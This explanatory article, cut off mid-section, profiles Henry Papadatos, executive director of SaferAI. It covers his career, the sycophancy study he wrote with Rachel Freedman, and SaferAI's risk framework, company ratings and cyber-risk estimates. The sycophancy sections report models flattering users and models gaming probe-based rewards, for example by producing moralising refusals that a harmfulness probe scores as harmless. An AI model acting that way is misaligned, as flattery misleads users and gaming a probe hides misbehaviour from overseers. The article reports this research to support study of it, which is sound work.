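# Henry Papadatos: career path to the leadership of SaferAI

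## From engineering student to executive director

Henry Papadatos is the executive director of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on managing risks from the most advanced AI systems. He trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university, and spent about six months researching language models at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined SaferAI in 2024, a year after Siméon Campos started it. SaferAI's staff estimate how much harm AI systems could do, help to write technical standards, advise policymakers and publish ratings of how well AI companies manage risk.

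Frontier AI, the field in which SaferAI works, usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which Papadatos wrote with 28 co-authors, uses the term a little more loosely, for any general-purpose system that can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the paper, most AI risk management standards predate such systems and deal with narrow AI, meaning software for one particular job. Much of SaferAI's work is an attempt to fill that gap.

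Risk management is the practice of identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, keeping risk below that level and assigning responsibility for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues divide the process into five stages. In planning, an organisation sets the scope of the exercise and its criteria for acceptable risk. In identification, it looks for sources of harm and the events they could cause. In analysis, it estimates how likely those events are and how severe the consequences would be. In evaluation, it compares these estimates with its criteria and decides whether to accept the risk. In mitigation, it reduces any unacceptable risk until it is acceptable. The order matters because a company that picks its criteria after seeing the test results can always pick ones that its model passes.

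AI companies set out their own version of this process in frontier safety frameworks, documents describing how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. SaferAI grades these frameworks. Its reviewers applied 65 criteria in the July 2025 round, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

### Lausanne and Berkeley

Most of the exact dates in Papadatos's career are self-reported. They come from a professional profile copied by the recruitment site Stackforce (*Henry Papadatos*). Other organisations confirm the main steps, but seldom the months.

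In the profile, Papadatos lists a bachelor's degree in microengineering and a master's degree in robotics and data science, both from EPFL, and an exchange year in microengineering at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. His student projects and internships, from 2018 to 2021, were in practical engineering and did not concern AI safety. He designed and built a parachute and ejection system for the university's rocket team, designed a circuit board to cool and protect the battery of a solar-powered boat, built a calibration bench for drones at the company Flybotix, and worked on the control system of a retinal imaging device at another company, Earlysight.

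The first sign of that interest is from September 2022, when Papadatos co-founded Safe AI Lausanne, a student group that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He says he left in July 2023. In its first year the group ran a weekly reading group, a seven-week seminar on AI safety and a ten-day bootcamp that taught technical safety skills to 20 students. EPFL lists it as one of its student associations. The group describes itself as a commission of Effective Altruism Lausanne, an association at EPFL and the neighbouring University of Lausanne whose members look for the best ways to help others and try to act on them.

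Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, probably helped fund the bootcamp. It recommended $21,092 for an EPFL student group called Lausanne AI Alignment to run a ten-day bootcamp on machine learning and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The length, subject and university match, and one campus is unlikely to have produced two such bootcamps, but Open Philanthropy does not use the name Safe AI Lausanne. If this was the same bootcamp, the grant came to a little over $1,000 per student. Safe AI Lausanne continued without Papadatos, and in March 2026 it started a new fortnightly series, which it announced in *AI Safety Reading Group*.

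From October 2023 to April 2024, Papadatos was a visiting student researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student there, supervised his work on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Papadatos and Freedman published the results in December 2024 as *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. In a news item of the same title, CHAI confirms the visit and the supervision but mistakenly places Papadatos at ETH, EPFL's sister university in Zurich. The paper and his own profile both list EPFL.

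CHAI also describes him as a master's student at the time of the visit. The profile lists no job between Berkeley and SaferAI, so SaferAI looks like his first regular post after university, and he was running the organisation 18 months later.

### SaferAI and the change at the top

Campos came to SaferAI from a similar starting point, but with more experience founding organizations. He had worked for a year on a language model startup in 2021 and co-founded EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that has trained hundreds of students in AI safety. Foresight Institute, which made Campos a fellow in 2024, described SaferAI's purpose at that stage as building the infrastructure for auditing general-purpose AI and managing its risks. By then, Campos was already working in the international and European standards bodies. An early SaferAI recruitment page lists among the organization's successes its work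 in the committee that writes the technical specifications for the EU's AI Act, a place in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and an invitation to a hearing before the French parliament's commission on science and technology. SaferAI was still developing its company ratings.

Papadatos joined SaferAI in May 2024 as a technical AI governance researcher. Technical AI governance is technical work that supports rules and oversight, such as developing ways to measure what a model can do. He became managing director in September 2024, under Campos, who remained head of the organisation.

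The fullest description of the team in this period is on Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers fund projects and post their reasoning. Campos led SaferAI as founder and executive director. Malcolm Murray, a former managing vice president at the research firm Gartner with more than ten years in risk management, ran the research on quantitative risk assessment. Policy was led by Chloé Touzet, who has an Oxford doctorate and spent five years as a researcher at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. James Gealy, an engineer, led the standards work, and Gábor Szórád, an entrepreneur who had managed teams of more than 8,000 people, handled product development. Cornelia Kutterer, formerly Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs, was an adviser. Papadatos is listed as managing director, but the work listed for him is the technical side of the ratings, so it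 is hard to tell how much of the daily management he did.

SaferAI did not disclose a full list of its funders, but it told the grantmaker that it had several, both institutional and private, from the wider AI safety field. Campos drew no salary and supported himself from other grants. The leadership proposed using some of its next $300,000 to move him onto the payroll. Overall, it thought SaferAI could use at least €2 million more.

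Campos and Papadatos held their separate titles for about a year. On 26 April 2025, a Singapore government conference introduced Campos as founder and chief executive, and as executive director in the biography underneath (SCAI, *Siméon CAMPOS*, 2025). Papadatos published an article that July as managing director, the title also given on his author page (AI Frontiers, *Henry Papadatos*). Both men then signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal launched in September 2025. Its *Individual Signatories* page lists Papadatos as managing director and Campos as founder and executive director, so Papadatos had presumably not yet become executive director when they signed.

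Papadatos says he became executive director in November 2025. No second source gives the month, but two organisations confirm the change. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, introduces him as executive director in its notice for an online event, *Inside SaferAI*. OECD's *Siméon Campos* now describes the founder as "founder and a board member". Apart from the job title, that biography matches the Singapore one of April 2025 almost word for word, which suggests that somebody updated the old text after the handover.

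Neither man's profile gives a reason for the change. Papadatos's former superior remains at SaferAI as a board member. A nonprofit's board normally oversees its executive director, so Papadatos probably answers to that board.

Several biographies still list Papadatos as managing director, including OECD's *Henry Papadatos*, the one at AI Frontiers, and the introduction to his own profile, which gives his newer post a few lines below.

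### An outside assessment of the leadership

Adam Gleave, co-founder and chief executive of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, assessed SaferAI for a grant on Manifund around spring 2025, while Campos still led it. He wrote that in under two years SaferAI had become a reputable and informed source on AI risk management and standards, with a team of varied and relevant experience and good connections among policymakers. He had roughly $125,000 left to give and gave most of it to SaferAI, about a quarter of his whole Manifund budget. He added that he had not searched widely for alternatives and was claiming only that SaferAI met his standard for projects of its kind, not that it was the best use of the money. He had no significant relationship with the team and spoke to Campos once or twice a year at conferences.

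He worried about management because SaferAI was growing fast under what he called "an inexperienced leadership team" while working on standards, ratings and direct policy advice. These projects supported one another, but the same few people had to coordinate them all. According to the grant description, many of the staff were also junior, including Campos, and the experienced ones had mostly worked in neighbouring fields such as aviation standards or labour policy. The team had all the necessary skills, but combining them was difficult. SaferAI's answer was to try a more focused approach over the following six months.

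The handover alone did little to address this concern, because Papadatos was, if anything, newer to leadership than Campos. But SaferAI did look for help with management. In the autumn of 2025 it advertised for a chief operating officer. One listing, *Chief Operating Officer* on data.org, gave a deadline of 31 October. In another, *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*, SaferAI said it hoped to fill the post by November, the month Papadatos took over.

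The advertisement shows fairly clearly where SaferAI was under strain. The new officer was to take charge of fundraising, hiring and operations, secure more than $1 million in committed funding within six months, and manage enough of the staff to cut the executive director's direct reports from five to three. SaferAI also wanted someone who could keep the organisation at full performance in the executive director's absence, set up performance reviews and improve project management. It had a central office in Paris and was about to open another in London, which would require more coordination. These needs would probably have been familiar to Gleave, who had noticed the lack of a seasoned manager. But the post required only two years or more of experience in strategic leadership or operations, so the search might not have produced one. It is unclear whether SaferAI filled the post.

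There is less sign of the narrower focus. By the time of its event with BlueDot Impact, when Papadatos was already executive director, SaferAI had four streams of work: risk modelling, frontier AI risk management (which included the ratings), standards, and policy. It was still doing all three activities that Gleave had thought were a lot for one small leadership team, and it now also advised leading AI companies on putting their safety frameworks into practice. The risk modelling seems to have grown too. At the time of the grant it had concentrated on the use of language models in cyberattacks, and the event notice adds chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI. SaferAI was also growing in nearly every area, with openings for a standards researcher, a governance researcher, a research engineer and a policy associate. It may have dropped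 smaller projects within these streams, or narrowed its work for six months and then widened it again, but "more focused" does not fit the organisation that Papadatos took over well.

Most of the experienced staff whom Gleave had counted in SaferAI's favour stayed through the change. The February 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues lists Murray, Gealy and Papadatos as authors from SaferAI. Gealy was still leading the standards work in May 2026, when he gave the talk announced in Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. European Forum Alpbach's *Chloé Touzet*, a speaker page for its 2026 programme, lists Touzet as SaferAI's policy lead.

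## The sycophancy study with Rachel Freedman

The sycophancy paper from Papadatos's time at Berkeley appeared as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. It deals with flattery, which language models can learn as a side effect of training on human judgements. Papadatos and Freedman built a small detector for flattery and used it to correct the scores that steer a model's answers. In their main test, the ordinary scores made answers more sycophantic, while the corrected scores made them less so.

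Papadatos is the first author, ahead of Freedman, his supervisor, and the code for a side experiment is in his GitHub account. Both facts suggest that he did most of the experiments. The general subject probably came from Freedman, who worked on reward modelling, the part of training that the study tries to repair. Freedman's CV lists Papadatos as a mentee from 2023, after two interns whose projects had also become workshop papers.

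### How human feedback can reward flattery

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. The reward model also picks up the annotators' bad habits. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, it will score such answers higher, even if they would say they don't want flattery. Annotators can't easily correct this, because the pattern may show only across many comparisons.

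The study builds on Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), which found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and looked for its cause in human preference data. Papadatos and Freedman concentrated on feedback sycophancy, in which a model praises a text because the user likes it or criticises it because the user doesn't. They chose it because the earlier work had found that it increases under best-of-N sampling, which is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, without changing the language model itself.

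Earlier remedies had only partly worked. Papadatos and Freedman describe how Jerry Wei and colleagues retrained models on synthetic examples. This cut sycophancy by an average of 20% on one set of survey questions, but the improvement did not carry over to politics or philosophy. Nina Rimsky and colleagues instead adjusted a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Subtracting a "sycophancy" direction from the activations reduced sycophancy, as expected, but adding it did too.

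### The probe and the penalty

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Papadatos and Freedman trained theirs on the activations of the reward model, not those of the language model that writes the answers. During training, a sigmoid function turned the probe's sum into a probability. They then removed the function and used the sum as a sycophancy score, S, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others.

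The researchers used four small datasets. The first had 100 multiple-choice examples in which the user gives an opinion about language research and the sycophantic answer agrees. Trained on these alone, the probe gave a positive score to any agreement, even with plain facts. So they added 100 examples in which the user says whether a film review is positive or negative, and an answer counts as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant are both wrong. For the third dataset, GPT-4 wrote a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer to each of 53 open questions, such as whether to agree that 2+2=5 if this makes someone happy. The researchers checked these 106 answers by hand. The last dataset had 92 comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Comments that echoed the user's opinion counted as sycophantic, and more neutral ones did not.

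Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on each layer and chose the one from layer 16, which classified 94% of the test examples correctly. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 80 examples, so the probe made roughly five mistakes. Its results on political questions outside its training data are better evidence that it had learned something general. On those questions, it scored sycophantic answers 2.9 points higher on average than the others.

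The new reward is the old one minus a multiple of the sycophancy score:

R̂(t) = R(t) − λ · S(t)

Here t is a question with its answer, R is the ordinary reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose λ, they generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much R and S varied among them. They set λ so that the penalty's standard deviation was, on average, 0.75 times the reward's, so the ordinary reward still counts for more.

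An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that the standard deviation is 2 for the reward and 3 for the sycophancy score. Then λ is 0.75 × 2 / 3, or 0.5. A user says that they love their poem, and the language model writes two comments:

| Comment | Reward R | Sycophancy score S | New reward R − 0.5 × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Measured | 5 | −2 | 6 |

The measured comment scores higher under the new reward, which reverses the ordinary ranking. Because S can be negative, the formula gives the measured comment a bonus as well as penalising the gushing one. The gushing comment would still score higher if its ordinary reward were more than 2.5 points above the measured comment's, instead of 1.

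### The poem test

To measure sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman asked a model for feedback on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after "I really like the poem" and once after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback after each opinion was more positive than the neutral version. The positivity gap is how often the feedback was more positive after "like" minus how often it was more positive after "dislike", in percentage points. It should be near zero if the user's opinion doesn't affect the feedback and 100 if the feedback follows it completely. Starling-LM, an open model trained with RLHF, gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points.

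For the main experiment they used 300 poems, answers from the language model OpenChat-3.5, and UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. As N rose towards 32, the gap widened when they selected answers by UltraRM's ordinary reward and narrowed when they used the new reward.

This is good evidence that the penalty changes which answers are selected, but weaker evidence that the selected answers are better. The probe had learned from comments on poems, where neutral feedback counted as honest, so the penalty may have worked partly by selecting blander comments, which would also shrink the positivity gap. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

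The first reward model they tested was Starling-RM, the 7-billion-parameter model behind Starling-LM. It already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, contrary to what the Anthropic study would suggest, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman thought that Starling-RM might lack the human bias because it had learned only from AI-generated preferences, but they noted that the AI was itself sycophantic. Alternatively, the model might have been too small to learn to reward flattery. They then switched to UltraRM, which was larger and had learned partly from human preferences. Choosing a reward model likely to have the problem is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it means the study can't show how common the problem is.

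The judge was also unreliable. In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two comments. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 27.5%, so they dropped the reasoning, ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The remaining noise should affect both rewards about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap widened with one and narrowed with the other. The study was also constrained by cost, as the main experiment alone took $300 in GPT-4 fees.

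They found a similar fault while preparing the film-review data. They wanted only reviews that the model Llama 2 could classify correctly, but it kept choosing whichever answer had the label "(B)". With the original labels it got 100% of the positive reviews right and 15% of the negative ones. With "(P)" and "(N)" as labels, the figures were 75% and 96%. Freedman (2024) warned other researchers about this in *Your LLM judge may be biased*.

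Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes may fail on unfamiliar data and that the method needs access to the reward model, which many leading developers don't release. They did not train a language model with the new reward. Best-of-N sampling, which they used instead, only picks among answers a model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the model to write new ones that exploit the probe's mistakes.

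### What later research found

By 2026 other researchers had tested most parts of the idea, including its premise that preference training makes models sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models on three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

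*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same models. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. Both found a slight fall on comparable tests of another model, Tülu 3. The effect seems to depend on the preference data and the measure, so Starling-RM may not have been so unusual. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) supports this, as it found that human preference data favors agreement in some cases, often where agreement is appropriate.

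The most direct challenge to the remedy is *One Bias After Another* (2026), by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues. The researchers tested five reward models on questions that the models could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers then tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from the final layer's activations. Where the reward is a weighted sum of those activations, this is the same as subtracting a multiple of a probe's score, so the method closely resembles R − λS. It reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, with little loss of accuracy. It failed on sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm.

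Fein and colleagues used factual questions and a different probe, so their work is not a replication, but it bears on a question that Papadatos and Freedman did not test. Papadatos and Freedman added the film reviews so that the probe would not penalize justified agreement, but they did not check whether such agreement survived when the penalty was used to choose answers.

An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee control over a model's behavior. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) could detect sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy in one layer of a small model, but adjusting the activations there had unreliable effects. Adjusting a few attention heads, the components that carry information between words, worked better. It reduced the rate at which users talked the model out of a correct answer from 40.7% to 34.4% in one of the two models tested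 and from 51.7% to 25.0% in the other. This is less of a problem for Papadatos and Freedman, who used their probe to score answers rather than to steer a model, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the 94%.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) returned to the OLMo 3 case in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which cites the 2024 paper among approaches to sycophancy that have had little success. In their experiments, filtering the data and penalising individual answers did little more than slow the training. An AI judge found sycophancy in under 1% of the training examples, so these methods had almost nothing to act on. The researchers instead penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction when it preferred one answer to another. Sycophancy then stayed at about its earlier level, and the model kept the other benefits of training. The poem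 test was an easier case for a penalty on answers, because the comments being compared differed in how much they flattered the user.

Training against a probe may also teach a model to evade it, though early results were encouraging. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to choose the preferred answers for training a small model, and the share of toxic responses fell from 23% to about 14%. Newly trained probes could still detect toxicity afterwards, though the experiment had only one run. Fel and colleagues found that the risk depends on how the probe is used in training. In a test with a model that cheated at a number game, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training could directly alter the activations it read, but stayed at 87% or above when its score served only as a reward. The penalty in the 2024 paper is the safer kind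 because the probe reads a separate reward model that would not change during training.

A model can still learn to write text that merely scores well. In Fel and colleagues' longer runs against a harmfulness probe, the model produced moralising passages and repeated refusals, which the probe rated as harmless. A student project at Stanford had a similar problem with sycophancy. Training with a probe penalty lowered the model's probe score by more than one standard deviation, but an AI judge found no significant drop in how much the model deferred to the user. This was a single run on one model, and the probe penalty outweighed the other parts of the reward. Papadatos and Freedman limited that imbalance with their 0.75 rule, but nobody has shown that the rule would be enough in a full reinforcement learning run.

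## Risk management research and company ratings at SaferAI

Papadatos's work at SaferAI concerns how AI companies decide that a model is safe enough to build or release. SaferAI published its first company ratings in October 2024, five months after he joined. In 2025, he and his colleagues published a full account of the rating method, a closer study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, and an attempt to estimate in dollars how much AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks.

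### The first two editions of the ratings

In the first edition, SaferAI graded six companies from 0 (non-existent risk management) to 5 (strong). *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which counted as "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and the French company Mistral AI were "very weak", and Elon Musk's xAI got 0. Campos explained that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management. SaferAI therefore could not tell what the company was doing internally, and Campos hoped to raise its grade once it published more.

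SaferAI's researchers relied on what each company had published, including research papers and the system cards that accompany new models, and did not test any models themselves. They judged how each company looked for risks, decided which ones were acceptable, and reduced the rest. SaferAI explained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that they left out internal governance because it influences all the other scores, so including it might have counted the same strengths twice. Companies did worst on risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation has decided to accept, and none had stated theirs in numbers.

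The second edition came out on 17 July 2025. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, according to TIME. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit with its own index of AI companies, noted in its newsletter that SaferAI had rated 12 companies this time and found all of them weak or very weak.

SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 scores measure different things, so Anthropic's apparent fall from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) to 35% is hard to interpret. In 2025 SaferAI added governance, split the assessment into 65 criteria, and gave credit only for what companies had written in their frontier safety frameworks. Semafor was therefore wrong to call the 2024 edition "the same analysis". Some of Anthropic's fall was probably real, since TIME reported that the company had removed commitments on insider threats from its policy days before it released its Claude 4 models, but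 the totals don't show how much of the difference this explains. xAI's rise is easier to interpret, because the company had published a draft framework in the meantime.

Accounts of who made the ratings differ. Papadatos's OECD biography says he "spearheaded" the rating system. It also says he was still developing a risk management framework, almost certainly the one SaferAI published in February 2025, so the claim must refer to the first edition of the ratings. The Manifund grant description credits him only with the technical side and credits Gábor Szórád with product development. Journalists quoted Campos in both years. These accounts are compatible if Papadatos led the work on the method, Szórád made it usable by the public, and Campos spoke for the organisation he headed. But Papadatos probably supplied the biography himself, so the Manifund description is safer to rely on.

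### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) sets out the method in full. Campos and Papadatos are equal first authors, which makes the paper better evidence of Papadatos's own contribution than any description of the ratings. The six authors criticized AI companies' safety policies for making little use of methods that industries such as aviation and nuclear power had refined for decades. Their framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

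A company begins by identifying risks. It goes through published lists of known risks, and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Its staff and outside testers then look for unlisted risks, a process called open-ended red teaming. They might find, for example, that a model can learn hazardous biological knowledge from long documents a user gives it, even though it learned none in training. Finally, the company models the most serious risks by writing out, step by step, how each could lead to real harm.

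In analysis and evaluation, the company first sets its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues would have preferred regulators to set it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator had set such a limit for AI, so they wanted companies to state one themselves.

SaferAI had explained why this matters in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Its staff kept running into the same argument about whether a company's safeguards were good enough for a dangerous model. One person would describe an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other would put the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, call that acceptable. They disagreed about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model could settle.

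The company then turns its tolerance into two thresholds that it can measure. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous the model is, usually through its score on a test of some capability. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. Campos and colleagues connect them in an example that they describe as fictional:

- **Risk tolerance:** a chance of less than 1% per year of causing $500 million in economic damage.
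- **Capability threshold:** a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI models.
- **Required safeguard:** security level 3, on a scale of how hard the model is to steal.

Once a model reaches 60%, the company must have level 3 security or stop development until it has it. Any two of the three values (risk tolerance, model score and security level) determine the third. If the company lowered its tolerance to 0.1%, it would have to require stronger security at 60% or introduce level 3 at a lower score. The risk model connects the three values because it includes an estimate of how likely each step from capability to damage is.

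The example covers only theft. Good security doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing a model, so the company would also need a threshold for something like how often users get past its filters.

In risk treatment, the company implements safeguards and monitors them. Containment measures protect the model from theft or escape, and deployment measures such as filters limit misuse. A sufficiently capable model also needs "assurance processes", which provide positive evidence that it won't cause harm. The authors acknowledged that, in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so under their rule a company whose model needed such guarantees would have to stop.

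Risk governance defines who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. A senior manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but makes no risk decisions. The board oversees the managers, and internal auditors report to the board. Campos and colleagues wanted companies to do most of the preparation before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and a company close to a release date will be tempted to compromise.

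### What twelve companies had promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the newest of SaferAI's three sets of scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, and later revised the paper. Lily Stelling is the first of its six authors, all from SaferAI, and Papadatos is the last. The last place often goes to a senior colleague who oversaw the work, which would fit his job by then.

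The sample consists of 12 companies that had published a safety framework, as they had promised around the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six others had made the same promise but had not published one. One of the six was Mistral, which SaferAI had rated "very weak" in 2024 and which received no score this time.

Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states, in words or numbers, the most risk it will accept in each area. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. They weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was, but gave the four components equal weight.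 They ignored research papers and system cards because these may describe something a company did only once, and because large companies publish more of them.

The overall scores of the five companies that TIME listed had changed by no more than two points since July. The table gives the newest scores for these five and for G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The last column is a simple average of the identification, analysis and treatment scores, which excludes governance to show how much it affects the overall score.

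| Company | Overall | Governance | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none scored above 10% on having a way to find new kinds of risk. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54%. They take this to suggest that companies could do much better by adopting practices their competitors already have. That is reasonable for each practice separately, but no company has shown that it can adopt them all together.

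The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the order. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would be ahead of Anthropic, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. G42's position also deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Small gaps also mean little. Meta is about one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, another ratings project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

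Stelling and colleagues reply that they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that critics can check them and reach their own conclusions. The main finding doesn't depend on how they weighted the four components, because no company reached 50% in any of them and so no weighting could raise a company's overall score to 50%.

Google DeepMind also objected, telling TIME that the July ratings did not take all its safety efforts into account. Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company with a brief framework may score too low, and a careless one with a detailed framework too high. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They argue that outsiders can't check what companies don't write down, and that a framework is supposed to make such checks possible. This is a good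 reason to score documents, but the scores still do not measure how safely companies behave. A company can even earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, because SaferAI checks whether a process exists on paper, not whether it works.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July.

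The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent and broader comparison, in which reviewers grade companies in six domains, including technical research as well as safety frameworks. They placed Anthropic first overall, though OpenAI scored higher on risk assessment, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger levels, continuing a pattern that Stelling and colleagues had noticed.

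### Estimating harm from cyberattacks

To use the February 2025 framework as intended, a company needs numbers that connect test scores to levels of harm, but few existed at the time. In a pilot the next month, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers asked cybersecurity experts to turn Cybench results into probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) went much further by modeling nine kinds of cyberattack. Malcolm Murray is the first of its 20 authors and Papadatos the last.

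Each model has the same basic form:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

An invented example shows why the researchers estimate all four factors. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI then raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 12, the success rate to 3% and the cost per success to $1.1 million, the expected damage more than doubles to about $47.5 million, although no single factor has risen by more than half.

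The researchers first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then looked at how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty, taken from Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated these changes in a Delphi study. They gave ranges of uncertainty, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

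A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), contrasts this approach with a simpler proposal that multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. SaferAI's method assigns a separate probability to each step of an attack, which gives critics more to check but requires more guesses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The estimates rose significantly further for a future system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

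These results rest on expert guesses, and their errors multiply when the estimates are multiplied together. If each of the four estimates is 50% too high, the total is about five times too high. In the Delphi study, experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable systems.

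The language models came close to the human experts on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities. They were also more confident, especially about highly capable AI. If the human experts are right, the risk models that rely on simulated experts probably understate the risk.

SaferAI replies that companies already make such guesses whenever they declare a safeguard sufficient, and that publishing a number at least lets experts see where they disagree. It also points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but improved as outsiders criticised them. This second reply is weaker, because nuclear engineers could compare many of their estimates with records of how often equipment failed. Cybersecurity researchers have similar records for ordinary attacks, but much less evidence of what AI adds to them.

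Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, so a company could not use their study to replace the fictional 60% on Cybench with a real threshold.

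## Policy roles and public positions

AI companies can ignore SaferAI's advice about risk thresholds more easily than a regulator's. Papadatos has contributed to official guidance for these companies in the EU and at the OECD, and has argued publicly for stronger international rules. His official roles were all advisory, and most of what is known about them comes from his own profile.

### Advising the EU and the OECD

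The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet them. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

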